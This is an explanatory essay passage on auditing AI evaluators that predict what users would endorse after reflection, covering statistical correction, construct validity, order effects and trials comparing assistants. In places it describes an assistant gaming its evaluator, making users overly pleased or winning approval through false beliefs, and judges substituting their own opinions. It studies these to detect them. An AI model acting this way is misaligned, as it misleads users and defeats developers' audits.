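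If the evaluator predicts an average endorsement rate of 0.80 overall and 0.78 in the audit, but only 0.68 of users in the audit endorse the help, it overestimates endorsement there by 0.10. The developer subtracts that error from the overall average to get an estimate of 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.68) = 0.70. This is slightly higher than 0.68 because the evaluator's average prediction was lower in the audit than overall, which suggests that the audit cases were somewhat harder than usual.

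The benefit depends on the evaluator's accuracy. If it makes yes-or-no predictions and is wrong 15% of the time, each audited user contributes a variance of 0.15 − 0.10² = 0.14, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for an audit that ignores the predictions. Five hundred follow-ups are then about as precise as 750 without the evaluator, provided that it has scored far more than 500 conversations. If it is wrong 25% of the time, the variance is 0.24, and the developer would do better to ignore its predictions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a version called PPI++ avoids this loss of precision by adjusting how much the predictions count.

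*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests methods of this kind on public data about which chatbot answers people prefer. With 100 human labels, intervals designed to contain the true rate 90% of the time did so 90.9% of the time. Much of the available gain came from correcting the scale of the evaluator's scores, which requires few labels.

These methods estimate averages, but an evaluator can be right on average without being able to tell users apart, as tests with simulated users showed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' own ratings, found that giving every case the same suitable number produced almost no average error, even though the number contained no information from any judge.

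Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem of missing replies either. If only a fifth of the audited users answer, 0.68 is the rate among people who answer surveys, and if other users would have answered differently, the corrected estimate is biased too. Most versions also assume that the developer chooses which cases to label without looking at earlier answers. If the developer keeps sampling whatever kind of conversation has just produced a surprising amount of regret, they need one of the newer methods that allow for this.

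### What the verdicts measure

An evaluator that perfectly predicts what users say after a week might be predicting their politeness, or how much they like the assistant, rather than what they would endorse on reflection. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality traits, which nobody can observe directly, as does anyone testing the "mental rewards" in *MTRec*, which have no true values to compare them with. A test has construct validity if its results reflect what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

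Developers of AI tests often neglect construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models and found that only 53.4% gave any evidence of it. The review distinguishes several kinds of evidence, four of which apply readily to reflective judgments.

| Kind of validity | What the developer checks | A bad sign in the sibling case |
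|---|---|---|
| Content | The procedure covers the considerations that matter | The user never hears the sibling's side |
| Convergent | Different reasonable procedures lead to similar verdicts | The user endorses the message after a calm week but rejects it after talking to a friend |
| Discriminant | The verdict isn't really a measure of something else | Users who like the assistant endorse everything it writes |
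| Predictive | The verdict fits what people do afterwards | The user endorses the message, then asks for help apologising for it |

Because a person can't go through the same week again under a different reflection procedure, a developer could randomly assign users to a calm week alone, a conversation with a friend, or a session with the relevant documents. If 70% of the first group, 68% of the second and 52% of the third endorse similar messages, the documents probably contain something that users don't get from time alone or a friend. To test whether the same person reaches the same judgment under different procedures, the developer needs to take each person through two of them and vary the order.

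Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, which compares how conversations with AI models shift people's political opinions with how deliberative polls shift them. If the shifts match, that is some evidence that they reflect more than the quirks of one format, though both formats could leave out the same facts. The comparison also requires a steady supply of new polls. Deliberative polls have no public equivalent for family quarrels, so a developer would have to create one.

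### Order effects that survive reflection

Carlsmith worried that a person could reach different conclusions from the same material if they encountered it in a different order. There is good evidence that this happens to professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in varying order. The order affected all the groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so it influenced their considered views as well as their reactions to the cases.

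The same researchers later tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) by making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The pause was much shorter than a calm week, and trolley problems (dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several) are less familiar than siblings. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that telling people to reflect will remove such biases from their judgments.

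A developer can measure order effects by giving half the users the sibling's old letters before the medical notes, and the other half the notes first. If 65% of one group and 45% of the other endorse the message, an arbitrary design choice has changed the endorsement rate by 20 percentage points. The developer can average over both orders so that neither determines the training labels. For an individual user, though, the most accurate prediction may be that their judgment depends on what they read first.

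The stability of a user's verdict across sessions is also useful evidence, as it was in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment with gambles. Repeated sessions can reveal when a verdict depends on mood or inattention, but not when it depends on a lasting false belief.

### The evaluator's own opinions

A model asked to predict what a user would endorse on reflection may substitute its own opinion for the user's. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) provides some evidence of this from simulated votes on American policy issues. When the researchers gave more weight to people's long-term interests, the models' predictions moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but closer to the models' own default positions on issues without clear agreement.

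The same could easily happen with a prompt about a calm week, and overall accuracy would not reveal it. Suppose 80% of users end up agreeing with the model's own opinion of the message, and the evaluator is right about 90% of them but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which looks respectable. To detect the problem, a developer can ask the model for its own opinion of each message, then measure accuracy separately for users whose verdicts differ from it.

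### When more than one verdict is acceptable

After a calm week, a user may think that either sending the message or not sending it would have been reasonable. A form that lets the user tick only one box can't record this. Someone who is indifferent and ticks "I would send it again" produces the same label as someone who would be upset not to have sent it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how tests of AI judges are affected when a human rater considers more than one answer acceptable. Developers usually combine several human ratings into one label, treat it as correct, and prefer the judge that matches it most often. But people and models may choose differently among acceptable answers. A judge can then score lower for choosing an answer the human also considered acceptable, or higher for matching the human's arbitrary choice. Across 11 rating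 tasks and nine commercial models, the usual approach sometimes selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected by the paper's method.

With that method, raters give every answer they consider reasonable. In the audit's follow-up, users could select every option they could stand by: the message as sent, the message without the two sentences, or no message. The evaluator would predict the chance that the user selects each option. If the user could stand by all three, there is little to warn them about, but if they could stand by only the shorter version, there is a strong case for pointing out the two sentences.

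This gives the developer less decisive labels, which fit poorly with a training method that learns from winners and losers. It is probably still worth doing for personal decisions, where forcing a choice between two acceptable options would teach the evaluator a preference nobody has.

### Training on a day and testing on a week

A developer can check whether an evaluator has learned anything general about reflection by training it on short reflection and testing it on longer reflection. For example, the evaluator might learn from verdicts given after an hour and a day, then predict verdicts after a week and a month. The fairest measure is again accuracy on the verdicts that changed, in this case between the first day and the later date. If all verdicts are counted, a model that copies each person's verdict from the first day will look good.

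Further reflection can reverse an early change in judgment. Suppose 80% of users endorse an angry message immediately, 35% do so after a day, and 60% after a week. An evaluator that extrapolated from the first two figures would predict that almost no users would endorse the message after a week. An accurate prediction has to account for the regret after a day being partly a mood, and for the complaint behind the message possibly outlasting it.

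The test should also include new people and new kinds of decisions. An evaluator that has seen a user's verdict on one quarrel may recognise the same quarrel in the test, and one trained only on family messages may fail with career advice. If it predicts well for both new people and new decisions, the developer has more reason to trust its predictions slightly beyond the longest follow-up, perhaps at two months when the data stop at one. Success at one month is much weaker evidence that it can predict what users would endorse after ten years.

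### Checking assisted users against experts

Christiano's amplification replaces long reflection with help from AI systems. Sandwiching tests such help on questions where better judges already exist. Non-experts try to answer the questions with an AI system's help, and experts who took no part check the results. The test measures how much the help narrows the gap between the non-experts' unaided performance and the experts' performance.

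In the sibling case, ordinary users could judge whether an assistant's summary of the care-home contract is fair, first alone and then with help from another copy of the assistant. An elder-care lawyer would check their verdicts. If users agree with the lawyer 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, and two lawyers agree with each other 95% of the time, the help closes 20 points of the 35-point gap between unaided users and lawyers.

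The design needs a check for deference. If users with help just repeat what the assistant tells them, their 80% accuracy reflects the assistant's knowledge rather than their own judgment. The developer could have the assistant argue for the wrong reading of the contract in some sessions, as Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people bad rules of choice. Users whose accuracy drops below 60% in those sessions would have done better without help.

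Sandwiching works for the contract because a lawyer understands it better than the user does, but no expert knows better than the user whether the user's complaint was worth a quarrel. A partial substitute is to let the user spend a day with a lawyer, a doctor and a family mediator, then treat the user's verdict as the expert verdict. An evaluator or an AI-assisted session that usually matches such verdicts would save users a lot of time. The verdicts would still depend on which experts the developer hired.

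### When the assistant changes

An evaluator can become inaccurate when a new version of the assistant answers the same questions differently. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, designed an audit to detect this. They used a small number of expensive labels to learn how a cheap AI judge's scores translate into real quality. For each new version of the assistant, they checked whether that translation's average error was still zero.

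The test covered 4,961 prompts and five versions of an assistant. The translation held for a copy of the original, a larger model, and a version with different instructions. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked that version last, so a developer could have relied on the ranking but not the score. Without correction, the judge's 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

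The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistical method but provides no evidence about people's later judgments. An unhelpful assistant is also easy to detect. Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing each version with 50 to 200 new labels. If individual errors are typically about 0.45, then with 100 labels an average error has to exceed roughly 0.09 to be distinguishable from chance. An assistant that has learned to make users a little too pleased with it could produce a smaller error than that and pass several audits in a row.

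Errors can also cancel out. The evaluator might overrate confident messages by 0.2 and underrate hesitant ones by the same amount, so the average error is zero. Training would then push the assistant towards confidence. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately. The top tenth matters most for a system under optimisation, because optimisation will move its answers there.

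The developer can test this part of the range directly by having the evaluator choose from larger and larger sets of drafts and following up on the ones it picks. The numbers below are invented.

| Drafts to choose from | Predicted endorsement of the winner | Endorsement found at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 16 | 87% | 78% |
| 64 | 92% | 73% |

With one draft, the evaluator looks almost perfectly calibrated. With 64 drafts, its predictions are 19 points too high, and it chooses worse drafts than it does with four. A developer with these results should stop near 16 drafts and shouldn't use the evaluator for reinforcement learning without frequent new audits.

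Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor substitute for this test. Across six reward models, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the best of 16 answers. The correlation with quality after reinforcement learning was 0.37. These are weak results for a benchmark they present as a faithful predictor of how reward models will steer an assistant. The least accurate of the six models came second in both tests. The benchmark did identify the best model and did better than two older benchmarks, but six models are too few to establish much.

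Such gaps arise partly because an evaluator can do well across different requests without being able to compare answers to the same request. It may correctly predict that people regret angry messages more often than recipes, but fail to predict which of four angry messages a user would regret least. To use it for ranking, a developer has to test it on several drafts written for the same user.

### Randomly assigning users to evaluators

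The most direct test is to train one assistant with an evaluator of immediate approval and another with an evaluator of reflective judgments, then randomly assign users to them. After a week, all users go through the same reflection procedure. Liang and colleagues' television study was a small trial of this kind, but it used simulated purchases instead of following users for a week.

A real trial would need about 3,600 verdicts for each assistant to have a good chance of detecting a rise in endorsement from 70% to 73%. If a fifth of users reply, the developer would have to invite about 18,000 users per group. Missing replies can bias the comparison even when users are randomly assigned, because one assistant may leave more of its unhappy users too annoyed to answer.

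Later endorsement can't be the only outcome, because an assistant can raise it by persuading users of something false. The developer could give a randomly chosen half of each group an independent summary of the facts before asking for a verdict. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Endorsement without the summary | Endorsement with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 75% | 72% |
| Assistant B | 85% | 60% |

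Assistant B would win an ordinary trial, but its lead disappears once users have an accurate summary of events. This suggests that many of them approved of it because of false beliefs they had formed. This only shows up if the summary covers those beliefs, and the developer may not know what they are when they concern private matters. Users who have spent months with Assistant B may also distrust the summary.

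### Verdicts that nobody will give

All these tests compare predictions with something a person eventually says. They can't check predictions of a fully informed user's verdict, because no such user exists, and Sobel's objection raises the possibility that there is no single verdict to predict. They also can't check predictions of the ratings Christiano's Hugh would give with a thousand assistants and unlimited time, because in practice nobody will carry out that reflection.

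Extrapolating from short-term verdicts can't establish what users would endorse after much longer reflection. One evaluator might treat judgments as settled after a week, while another might predict that people slowly keep becoming more forgiving. Both could match every verdict collected after a day, a week and a month, yet the first could predict 60% endorsement after ten years of reflection and the second 90%. Choosing the simpler model, or the one with the more appealing prediction, wouldn't test either prediction. Follow-ups after a year would help to show which evaluator is more accurate, but only for the reflection that people do in an ordinary year.

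A developer can still check whether verdicts change less with each additional stage of reflection. If 20% of users change their minds in the first week, 5% in the next month and 1% in the month after that, another month of the same kind of reflection probably won't change much. But a user whose verdict hasn't changed for two months could still reverse it after learning a fact that the procedure never included, such as that their sibling had been quietly paying half the care-home bill.
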